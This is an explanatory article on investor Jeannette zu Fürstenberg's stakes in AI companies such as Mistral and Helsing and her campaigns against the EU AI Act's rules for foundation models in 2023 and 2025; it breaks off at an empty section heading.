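# Jeannette zu Fürstenberg's investor case against strict EU AI Act rules

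## Who Jeannette zu Fürstenberg is and what she has at stake

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg is a German venture capitalist. She is president of the US investment firm General Catalyst and runs its European business. She thinks artificial intelligence needs some rules, but that the European Union's rules for AI models are too heavy and come too early. She campaigned for this view in June 2023 with an open letter against the draft AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and again in July 2025 with a call to pause the finished law for two years.

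In the open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), zu Fürstenberg and her co-signatories accept that developers should have to test new models for safety before release and that AI-generated content should carry a standard label. They object to fixing rigid duties for models in law while "we know very little about the real risks". She was blunter in her own comment at the time, saying that the Act in its current form had "catastrophic implications for European competitiveness", according to a news report reposted on the blog Tecknowloggy (2023).

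She is open about her lobbying. Her profile on the website of her firm, General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, lists it among her activities and mentions the AI Act debate by name. She also has money in companies that must comply with the law. She could still be right, and an investor in start-ups may well see costs that legislators miss. But her investments are a reason to ask what she and her firms own, how long they have owned it, and which parts of the Act apply to it.

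### From family industry to General Catalyst

Zu Fürstenberg was born in 1982. Her mother's family owns Krohne, a German maker of industrial measuring instruments. Krohne is part of the *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized companies, many of them family-owned, that make up much of German industry.

In 2016 she and Robert Lacher founded La Famiglia, a venture capital fund in Berlin. It bought shares in very young companies in the hope that a few would grow large enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. Its access to old industry set it apart from other funds. According to the Milken Institute's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, established corporations as well as entrepreneurs put money into the fund, and its start-ups got early access to the market in return for taking La Famiglia on as a shareholder. In an interview with Lewin (2024), *General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral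 board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, she said that her team introduces start-ups to likely customers at a very early stage. She also said that the owners of Mittelstand firms are as eager for AI as large companies but lack the engineers to put it to use.

The firm was not large by American standards. It raised €250 million for its third fund in March 2023, as why.berlin reported in *Keeping It In The Family* (2023), and Tech.eu (2026) counts 39 European companies that it backed between 2016 and 2024. Its size matters less here than zu Fürstenberg's business with two groups that have different worries about the Act: start-ups that build AI, and manufacturers that want to use it in their factories and products.

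In October 2023 La Famiglia merged with General Catalyst. The two firms had already invested together in several companies, including the payments company Stripe and the defence company Helsing, according to General Catalyst's *Our Growing Family* (2023). Zu Fürstenberg and her partner Judith Dada joined General Catalyst as managing directors and partners, and La Famiglia kept its team, according to YPOG (2023), the law firm that advised La Famiglia. She explained the merger to Lewin by saying that Europe needed "more scaled capital" and that she had been sad to see companies "float away" once they outgrew what a seed fund could give them.

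She has since become president. Bits & Pretzels' *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, a speaker profile from a Munich start-up conference, puts General Catalyst's assets under management at $43 billion and the European investments she oversees at $1.8 billion. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio is unreliable, but Europe is plainly a small part of the firm. That part is growing, and General Catalyst told the news site Sifted, in a report that BeBeez reposted, that it planned to invest $1 billion a year in Europe.

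### What her firms own

The holding most relevant to the 2023 campaign is Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. La Famiglia invested in Mistral's €105 million first funding round. SiliconANGLE, in *Generating mania*, and Verdict both named it among the investors. Lightspeed, which led the round, announced it on 13 June 2023 in *Building With Mistral*, and Mistral AI gives the same date in its list of key dates.

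The round was announced 17 days before the open letter and one day before the European Parliament adopted the version of the AI Act to which the letter objected, a vote that Fortune (2023) dates to 14 June. Investors agree terms before they announce them, so her interest must be somewhat older than that. When zu Fürstenberg warned that investors might withdraw their capital from European models, her fund had just invested in Mistral, which builds them, and all three of Mistral's founders signed the letter with her. The investment probably gave her both a conflict of interest and first-hand knowledge. The timing also weakens her warning slightly, because Parliament's committees had approved their draft in May and the prospect of its becoming law did not keep her fund out of the round, though a seed investor could reasonably hope that the text would change.

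General Catalyst then bought more in round after round:

- In December 2023 it joined a €385 million round that valued Mistral at €2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI's €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023), a notice from the firm's lawyers.
- In June 2024 it co-led a round of about €600 million, which it announced in General Catalyst's *Tripling Down on Mistral AI* (2024).
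- In September 2025 it took part in a €1.7 billion round at a valuation of €11.7 billion, as the same lawyers reported in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI's €1.7 Billion Series* (2025).
- In September 2026 it was among the investors in a €3 billion round at €21 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI's €3 Billion Series* (2026).

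In its 2024 announcement, General Catalyst dated its partnership with Mistral to the company's "inception". That claim, and the "tripling" in the announcement's title, seem to make sense only if the firm counts La Famiglia's seed investment as its own. Neither the announcement nor the lawyers' 2026 notice gives the size of the holding, so readers can't work out from them what a lighter law would be worth to General Catalyst. Mistral's valuation rose about tenfold between the end of 2023 and September 2026.

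Her stake in Helsing is older and partly personal. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes AI software for fighter jets, submarines and other weapons. Zu Fürstenberg invested her own money that year because restrictions on military investments kept La Famiglia out. In September 2023, a month before the merger, General Catalyst led a €209 million round that La Famiglia joined, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), the law firm on the deal. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Helsing* (2023) already praised her connections in defence and industry as a strategic asset to the company. General Catalyst invested again in July 2026, when Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion (Helsing, 2026).

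General Catalyst first backed Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to law firms, in 2025. That May it co-led an $80 million round with the investment firm ICONIQ, and Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, said in a statement carried by LegalTechTalk that zu Fürstenberg would join the board. By March 2026 investors valued Legora at $5.55 billion in a round that again included General Catalyst, according to Legora's law firm, Goodwin (2026).

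By November 2024 she sat on the boards of both Mistral and Helsing, as Lewin noted. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) instead refers to "advisory boards" in *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, a speaker's biography for a June 2026 conference, and adds a fourth company, Parloa, which builds AI agents for customer service. An advisory board usually has no formal power over management, but either kind of seat gives her a close view of the business and a reason to care how it does.

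Her firm, General Catalyst, also has a stake in Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. It was among the significant investors when Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and it also invested in a later round that Anthropic announced. Anthropic competes with Mistral for business customers. Zu Fürstenberg did not have this tie to Anthropic in June 2023, when she still ran La Famiglia, but it now complicates the case she makes in the name of European sovereignty. A developer that sells its models in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever it has its headquarters. Lighter duties for models would therefore help Anthropic as well as Mistral, her firm's French holding, along with American rivals in which the firm has no share.

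### Aleph Alpha

A reader might expect to find Aleph Alpha on this list. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019, and for some years it was Germany's best-known developer of large language models. It promised customers "sovereign" AI, meaning AI whose models, computing and data stay under the control of the country or region that relies on it. Zu Fürstenberg argues for something close to this, and her fund was in Berlin.

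The published investor lists do not include her. For the round of July 2021, UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021) gives six firms: Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners as leaders, with LEA Partners, 468 Capital and Cavalry Ventures, which it also calls the company's first backers. For the round of November 2023, worth more than $500 million, Aleph Alpha (2023) named seven new investors:

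- the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence, a research park in Heilbronn
- Bosch Ventures
- the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl
- SAP
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise
- Christ&Company Consulting
- Burda Principal Investments

A year later Deutsche Bank (2024) also announced an investment. None of these announcements mentions La Famiglia, General Catalyst or zu Fürstenberg, and neither does Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha*, which lists all five funding rounds.

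The investor lists do not cover everyone who might hold shares in Aleph Alpha. The company's 2023 release says that existing investors also took part, but does not name them. In early 2026, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, Andrulis held 28 percent, the Schwarz Group just under 14 and Bosch around six, which leaves about half the company to other owners. Zu Fürstenberg could have a small private holding in that half, but no published source shows one, so there are no grounds for calling her an investor in Aleph Alpha. She demonstrably had a stake in its French competitor, Mistral, in June 2023.

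### How the AI Act works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and places almost no duties on spam filters or video games. Chatbots fall in between and must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine.

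Short of a ban, the strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, those whose uses are classed under the Act as a serious danger to safety or people's rights. DIGIT gives healthcare and hiring as examples. Before a company can sell software that ranks job applicants, it must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it. It must also show that the product meets these requirements. The employer who buys the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee it.

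This scheme works poorly for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The same model can write advertising copy in one product and sort job applications in another. If duties depend only on use, they fall on the company that builds the hiring software, which may know little about how the underlying model was made, and not on the model's developer, who does know. Parliament responded in June 2023 by placing duties on the developers of foundation models, whatever the use, and zu Fürstenberg and her co-signatories attacked those duties.

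The final Act keeps separate duties for models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models". Developers must document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

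These categories cover some of zu Fürstenberg's holdings but not others. The model duties apply directly to Mistral and to Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, which BeBeez also lists in General Catalyst's portfolio. Helsing is largely unaffected because the Act exempts AI made exclusively for military purposes. Legora's software for law firms isn't high-risk either, because the high-risk list covers AI that helps judges but not AI that helps solicitors draft contracts. The high-risk rules may matter more for Personio, a less famous holding that General Catalyst counts among her early successes. Personio makes software for personnel departments, and any AI feature that screens applicants would bring it under the rules for hiring.

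The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due from August 2026, until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them back. Because of this staging, opponents could still ask to delay parts of the Act after it was adopted. Zu Fürstenberg tried to change the text before adoption and asked for a delay afterwards.

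The first chance depends on how the EU makes law. The Commission writes a proposal, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the two bodies then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called a trilogue, to agree on a single text that Parliament and Council must both approve. Parliament's adopted version is therefore an opening position that national governments can still bargain down. In June 2023 Parliament was just entering these talks, as heise online noted in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, so the letter reached the negotiators while the rules for models were still undecided.

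## The 2023 open letter against rules for foundation models

Zu Fürstenberg and her co-signatories wrote their letter chiefly against Article 28b of the draft AI Act, which Parliament had added to the Commission's proposal. Parliament adopted the article with the rest of its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

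### Parliament's rules for foundation models

In the adopted text, the European Parliament (2023) defined foundation models without any threshold for computing power or for the size of the developer. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a developer would have had to:

- find and reduce the dangers it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment or to democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained
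- check that the training data were suitable and look for bias in them
- test the model throughout its development, with the help of independent experts, for safety, predictability and cybersecurity among other things
- limit the model's energy use, once technical standards for this existed
- write documentation that would help companies building on the model to meet their own duties
- run a quality management system
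- register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Parliament exempted most open-source AI components from the Act, but expressly not foundation models. A small team that gave its model away would have had the same duties under Article 28b as OpenAI.

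The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023), compared these rules to the ones for high-risk systems. It put the maximum fine at €10 million or 2 percent of annual revenue, whichever was higher. The percentage only matters for companies with revenue above €500 million, so a start-up could be fined at most €10 million, nearly a tenth of what Mistral had just raised in its first round. Regulators rarely begin with the maximum fine, but an investor in young companies had reason to notice it.

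### The argument of the letter

Zu Fürstenberg signed the letter and also organised it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs (Mukherjee, 2023). O told Reuters that they were aiming mainly at Parliament's version because it had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology.

About 160 people signed the letter, including Mistral's three founders, Hanno Renner of Personio and Antoine Bordes of Helsing. Zu Fürstenberg had an interest in all three companies. Nobody from Aleph Alpha signed. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed, although the signatories wanted Europe to catch up with American companies, including Meta. Most of the others came from firms more likely to buy foundation models than to build them, such as Siemens, Carrefour, Dr. Oetker and the games publisher Ravensburger.

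*Artificial Intelligence* argues that Parliament's rules would burden foundation models heavily, whatever people used them for. Companies that develop or use the models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, which could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw their capital from European AI. The result would be "a critical productivity gap" between Europe and the US. The letter argues that the damage would be large because generative AI is comparable in importance to the internet and the silicon chip, and because chatbots will replace search engines and so shape culture as well as business.

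The forecast is firmer in the German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, where the rules will "with great probability" drive out companies and capital. In the English version they only "could". Neither version gives figures for the costs, the number of companies at risk or the size of the gap.

The claim about costs is plausible for small developers. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune that companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, while start-ups might think twice about doing anything in Europe. A quality management system costs a twenty-person company proportionally far more than it costs Google. Ringe also thought the EU might benefit from regulating first, since other countries had copied its data protection law.

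The threat to move abroad is less convincing, because the draft already covered foreign providers, as Gibson Dunn pointed out. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have had to comply with Article 28b unless it gave up its European customers. Still, investors could reasonably worry that the rules might hurt a European start-up more than an American one, because the American company can grow at home first and deal with EU law later.

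The last step, from lost developers to lost productivity, is the weakest. A factory becomes more productive by using a good model, whoever made it. A productivity gap would open only if European firms also lost access to the best foreign models or had to pay much more for them. This was conceivable in June 2023, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had threatened in May to pull ChatGPT from Europe, though he soon withdrew the threat. But the signatories don't argue for this step. They have a better case on sovereignty, because a Europe without its own developers would depend on American ones even if its factories were productive.

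Zu Fürstenberg explained her warning of "catastrophic implications for European competitiveness" in a comment in The Verge's *European companies claim the EU's AI Act could 'jeopardise technological sovereignty'* (2023). She said that talented Europeans were leaving US companies to develop technology at home, and that rules that unfairly burdened young companies would put this spirit of innovation at risk. In the letter, she and her co-signatories asked for a different kind of law, which would have relieved Google and OpenAI too. They didn't ask for lighter duties for small developers, the obvious remedy for the problem she described.

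### What the signatories wanted instead

The signatories proposed that the law state only broad, risk-based principles. A dedicated EU body of experts, in dialogue with industry, would turn these principles into working rules and adapt them as the technology changed and real dangers emerged. Europe would also build a common framework with the US to create "a legally binding level playing field".

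This approach has considerable merit. EU laws take years to amend, and Parliament had written Article 28b only after ChatGPT made the subject urgent. Financial regulation often works similarly, with general duties in the statute and the detail left to a supervisor.

The signatories reject anchoring the regulation of generative AI in law, but they also write that safety testing before release, labelling of AI content and a duty of care are "requirements that must be enforced". A regulator can only enforce a requirement if a law gives it the power. Perhaps they meant that the law should require testing without specifying the test procedures. If so, their dispute with Parliament was narrower than the letter's wording suggests, because much of Article 28b was already general. It called for "appropriate" methods and left a lot to later technical standards.

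The concession is less clear in the German version, where the signatories write that safety tests and labelling are essential aspects that must of course be *geprüft* (examined or checked), which is much weaker than "enforced". They also call for a duty of care in development in the English version, but for transparency in the German one. Journalists interpreted the concession differently. The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU's new AI rules* (2023) reported that the signatories endorsed mandatory safety testing, while heise online understood them to consider self-regulation by the industry sufficient.

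Their argument from ignorance has a similar weakness. They say lawmakers should hold back because so little is known about the risks, business models and applications of generative AI. That follows if premature rules are harmful and hard to undo, while harm from the models would be small or easy to correct. If the models could do serious harm that is hard to reverse, the same ignorance is a reason for caution. The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A detailed technical limit written in 2023 might well have been wrong by 2025, but a duty to test models and document the results is a way to find out what the risks are. And the signatories are sure that generative AI will decide the standing of whole regions, though that forecast depends on the applications and business models they call unknown.

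A transatlantic framework would have taken a long time. In June 2023 US senators were still attending briefings on AI, as Fortune noted, and had no comparable law before them. Yet the signatories called such a framework a prerequisite for credible safeguards, which would in effect have let the US decide when Europe could act. O had earlier accepted that the two might differ. In 2022, while still in office, he said that Europe needed more regulation even if this meant a different framework from the American one, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

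### Tudorache's reply

Dragoș Tudorache, the liberal member who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, answered the letter the same day. He told Reuters that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and were reacting to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic". He added that their suggestions were already in the draft. He complained to The Verge of an "aggressive lobby of a few" and described the draft as a light regime that required only transparency.

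He was right that some of the people behind the letter had something to gain. Zu Fürstenberg's fund had just invested in Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory describes O as Mistral's main lobbyist and says he held shares in the company. So at least two of the three organisers had ties to a company that would have had to comply with Article 28b. These ties don't refute their argument, but readers could not have learned of them from the list of signatories, which identifies O only by his former government post.

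Tudorache was wrong about his own text, because Article 28b asked for much more than transparency. Developers had to reduce risks, examine their data, test their models and run a quality system. His claim that the draft already contained the signatories' suggestions was half true. Parliament did want an independent EU AI Office, but according to its summary the office would mainly advise, monitor and coordinate national authorities, whereas the signatories wanted a body that would write and adapt the rules itself. It is also hard to believe that all 160 signatories had failed to read the draft. One of them, Philipp Hacker, holds a chair in the law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina.

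### From three tiers to self-regulation

Spain held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated on behalf of the governments. For the trilogue meeting of 24 October, it proposed three tiers of rules. Some transparency duties would apply to all foundation models. More duties, including tests by outside experts, would apply to "very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by the computing power used to train them. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many users.

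Aleph Alpha, which had not signed the June letter, responded jointly with the European AI Forum (an association of European AI companies) and two smaller firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. Their statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), is more precise than the letter. They objected to using computing power to separate the tiers, though not to tiers as such. They argued that the number of operations indicates a model's size but not its danger, and that any fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy to get around.

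They wanted to sort models by openness instead. All developers would document their models, try to provoke failures in them (red-teaming) and cooperate with the authorities. Those who published the model, its risk analysis and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those who kept their models closed would also need regular red-teaming by approved outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards. This scheme would have suited European companies that release open models, but it would still have imposed binding duties, including testing, on every developer.

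In private lobbying, Aleph Alpha seems to have asked for less regulation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show the company insisting that lawmakers regulate only AI applications, not the models. The company had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Mistral had good access in Paris, where President Macron invited it and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder Stanislas Polu, who had signed the June letter, said afterwards that the state had announced a policy based on something he had said a week earlier.

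The negotiations broke down in November. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The firm blames the breakdown on a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies.

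The three governments then set out their position in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argue that the Act should regulate the application of AI, not the technology as such. They oppose "un-tested norms" for foundation models and dividing the models into two tiers. They propose "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document with information such as the model's size, intended use, known limits and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but lawmakers could add them if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the breaches.

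This reasoning is close to that of the June letter. O had made the same complaint about regulating a technology, and the signatories had made much the same point about acting before the risks were known. But the paper doesn't mention the letter, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no sympathy for the lobbyists, credits the three governments' shift to Mistral and Aleph Alpha and names zu Fürstenberg only as an initiator of the letter. The sources consulted do not show what part, if any, she played in the negotiations after June 2023.

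Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) that the agreement was expected to speed up the talks, but many experts thought it would wreck the law. Jascha Bareis reported in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that a group of them wrote to the German government on 28 November, saying that an AI Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure". Bareis argued that the plan would shift costs and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models.

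In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued that if a model is unreliable or its training data are biased, every product built on it inherits the fault, and the company that makes the product can repair only part of it. The institute added that the European Digital SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 enterprises, had raised the same concern about burdening application developers. The alliance's concern is a serious problem for the June letter, whose signatories spoke for European industry as a whole, because a Mittelstand firm that builds software on someone else's model may well want that model's developer to have legal duties.

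The critics also doubted that codes of conduct would bind anyone. The institute pointed out that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving a voluntary code on disinformation, and that model cards were already common. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. Bareis overstated things slightly by writing that there would be no external check or sanctions, since the governments had left room for both. Still, a penalty is a weak incentive if lawmakers only might introduce it, after an observation period of unspecified length.

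### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. They kept duties for all foundation models, now called general-purpose AI models, and reserved the heavier ones for models that might pose systemic risk. By default, a model falls into this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The deal thus included both the computing-power threshold that Aleph Alpha and its partners had opposed and the tiers that the three governments had opposed.

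Parliament had lost more, because ordinary models kept little more than the documentation and copyright duties from Article 28b. Evaluation, red-teaming and cybersecurity duties now applied only to models above the threshold. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) identified only OpenAI's GPT-4 as certainly above it, with Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others as candidates. European developers therefore started out with the light duties.

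The signatories of the June letter got a fair part of what they had asked for. The law now left much of the detail to codes of practice, which industry would help write and the Commission could approve, and it let the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law. This resembles the adaptable process they wanted. An AI Office followed in January 2024, though as part of the Commission rather than an independent body. However, the law kept binding duties that apply to models regardless of their use, and there was no transatlantic framework.

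The final law requires less safety testing than the English letter called for. The signatories wrote that testing before the introduction of new models must be enforced, and they didn't limit this to the largest models. Hacker, one of the signatories, seems to have meant this, as he called the basic duties "extremely toothless" and asked for mandatory red-teaming of all foundation models. He also wanted the threshold lowered to 10^24, which would have covered the models behind the free version of ChatGPT. He didn't think this would deter innovation, citing an estimate that put compliance at roughly 1 percent of development costs. To improve competitiveness, he wanted billions of euros in public money for computing, research and talent.

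The two companies at the centre of the lobbying were content with the final Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who had also signed the letter, called it "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was fine after significant improvements "on the finish line".

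## The EU AI Champions Initiative and the 2025 call for a two-year pause

In July 2025 Mensch nevertheless signed a letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative asking the European Commission to suspend much of the Act for two years. Zu Fürstenberg had launched the initiative, a coalition of European companies, five months earlier.

### The launch in Paris

Zu Fürstenberg presented the initiative in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, which President Macron hosted in Paris. It is a private undertaking, despite the "EU" in its name, and General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) says that the firm leads it. *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes it as "not an altogether European entity" because General Catalyst has its headquarters in Massachusetts and two New York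 investment firms, Blackstone and KKR, also play key roles.

The initiative still had access to the EU's top leaders. Its launch release, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, announced talks at the summit with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of 15 member states. More than 60 companies joined at the start, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, SAP, Siemens, Volkswagen and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, as well as start-ups close to zu Fürstenberg such as Mistral, Helsing and Personio. By July the coalition had 110 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025).

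The companies want established European industry to adopt AI faster and to buy more of it from European start-ups. La Famiglia had connected Mittelstand firms with start-ups in much the same way, but on a far smaller scale. Two of the example partnerships in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, a fuller version of the release, involve General Catalyst holdings: SAP builds Mistral's models into its business software, and Helsing analyses images from Loft Orbital's satellites. The initiative also had a position on the AI Act from its first day, as it wanted a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework".

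The launch made headlines mainly because more than 20 investors, including General Catalyst, said they were ready to spend €150 billion on AI in Europe over five years. A day later, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a separate EU plan to raise €200 billion, and said that European funds would "top up" the investors' pledge (Fortune, 2025). Three quarters of the EU's figure therefore came from the coalition, as the think tank CSIS also notes in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*.

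The coalition has not made public how much of the €150 billion was new. The release describes the money as "new capital and previously raised funds" without giving the amount of each. When Communications of the ACM asked, a spokeswoman repeated that the investors "stand ready" and gave no details. More than a year later, each investor's share was still secret, according to *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a guest article by the think tank Open Future on the website of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

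In Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026), Zuzanna Warso suspects that much of the pledged money would have been invested anyway. She notes that European AI companies raised about $17.5 billion in venture capital in 2025, up from just over $10 billion the year before. Her suspicion is reasonable, but these figures don't show whether it is correct. Investment would also have risen if the pledge had been entirely new money, and the pledge extends well beyond venture capital to data centres and energy.

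Warso's stronger argument is that the pledge was conditional. The investors would spend the money "when Europe succeeds" in creating a "competition-driven AI framework", which she reads as private financiers setting terms for public policy. At least one of them invested before those terms were met. General Catalyst joined Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for models had taken effect and before the Commission had proposed any delay. One investment is weak evidence about a pledge of this size, but General Catalyst had led the campaign, and Mistral was directly subject to those duties.

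### The letter of 3 July 2025

The signatories addressed their letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners. In the version on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website, they complain of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" that make it harder to build AI companies in Europe and to use AI in its industries. They accept that AI needs regulation, provided it is simple and practical.

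Their main reason for a pause was that the Act's supporting documents weren't ready. Standards bodies were still writing the technical standards, which turn duties such as "human oversight" into engineering requirements that a company can follow to show that a high-risk AI system complies with the Act. Developers of general-purpose AI models were waiting for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties for models. Those duties would begin in four weeks, and the Commission had already missed its 2 May deadline for the Code, as the Lexington Institute's *EU Rebuffs Its Leading Companies; Pushes Ahead with Stringent AI Act* points out.

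The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models before the key duties took effect. Companies would have time to prepare, and the Commission would simplify both sets of rules. The signatories said they had detailed proposals for this, but the letter doesn't contain them.

This argument is stronger than the one zu Fürstenberg and her co-signatories made in 2023, when they predicted damage from rules that didn't yet exist. Now they could point to specific documents that were late. But the delay came partly from the kind of law they had asked for in 2023, which left the details to experts, who then delivered them late. A more detailed statute would have been harder to correct, but companies would have known in 2024 what they had to do.

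The argument also doesn't justify a pause of two years in particular. If missing documents are the problem, the obvious remedy is to start the duties some months after the documents appear. Two years makes more sense if the aim is to change the law in the meantime, which the signatories say they also want.

Newspapers counted about 45 signatories on the day, and the initiative's website now lists 58. Zu Fürstenberg signed for the initiative, so General Catalyst's name doesn't appear on the list. The model developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed, as did many more companies that mostly use AI or build products on it, including Airbus, Lufthansa, TotalEnergies and the sugar producer Südzucker. Carrefour, Ravensburger and Personio had also signed in 2023. The European AI Forum signed too, although in 2023 it had proposed binding duties for every model developer. Several of the coalition's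 best-known founding members are missing from the list, including SAP, Siemens, Volkswagen and Helsing. Their absence could have many explanations, but the letter evidently didn't represent the whole coalition.

Some signatories had fairly narrow complaints. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that his firm was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". He objected that a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's AI system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, yet nobody could tell him what counts as substantial. He also feared that 27 national regulators would interpret the Act differently. Both are real problems for a company of Mirakl's size. A pause would solve them only if the Commission used it to define "substantial modification" and get the regulators to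 agree on how to interpret the Act.

A few days earlier, more than 30 start-up founders and investors, including some from the Swedish software company Lovable and the British video company Synthesia, had published their own letter in Sifted asking for a delay and calling the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb". Alphabet and Meta were also pressing for a delay in those weeks, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

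### The Commission's refusal and the Code of Practice

The Commission rejected the pause the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were fixed in law, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He was less firm about the Code of Practice, whose implementation the Commission was thinking of delaying until the end of 2025, the privacy association IAPP reported.

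The Commission's position was less firm than the refusal sounded. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, had told ministers on 5 June that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, described the Commission as "heavily divided". Andrews quotes both in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

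On 10 July, a week after the letter, the Commission published the Code of Practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models may pose systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, saying that Europe was on the wrong path, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Black Forest Labs and Anthropic as signatories.

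Mistral asked for a two-year pause in early July and signed the EU's code of practice within the month. These actions were consistent, since the duties for models were about to apply anyway and companies that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. But it is hard to believe that Mistral needed two years to prepare. The Code's publication removed the letter's main reason for postponing the model duties, although three weeks was very little time to read the Code and adapt to it before the duties took effect, as planned, on 2 August 2025.

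### How the high-risk rules came to be postponed

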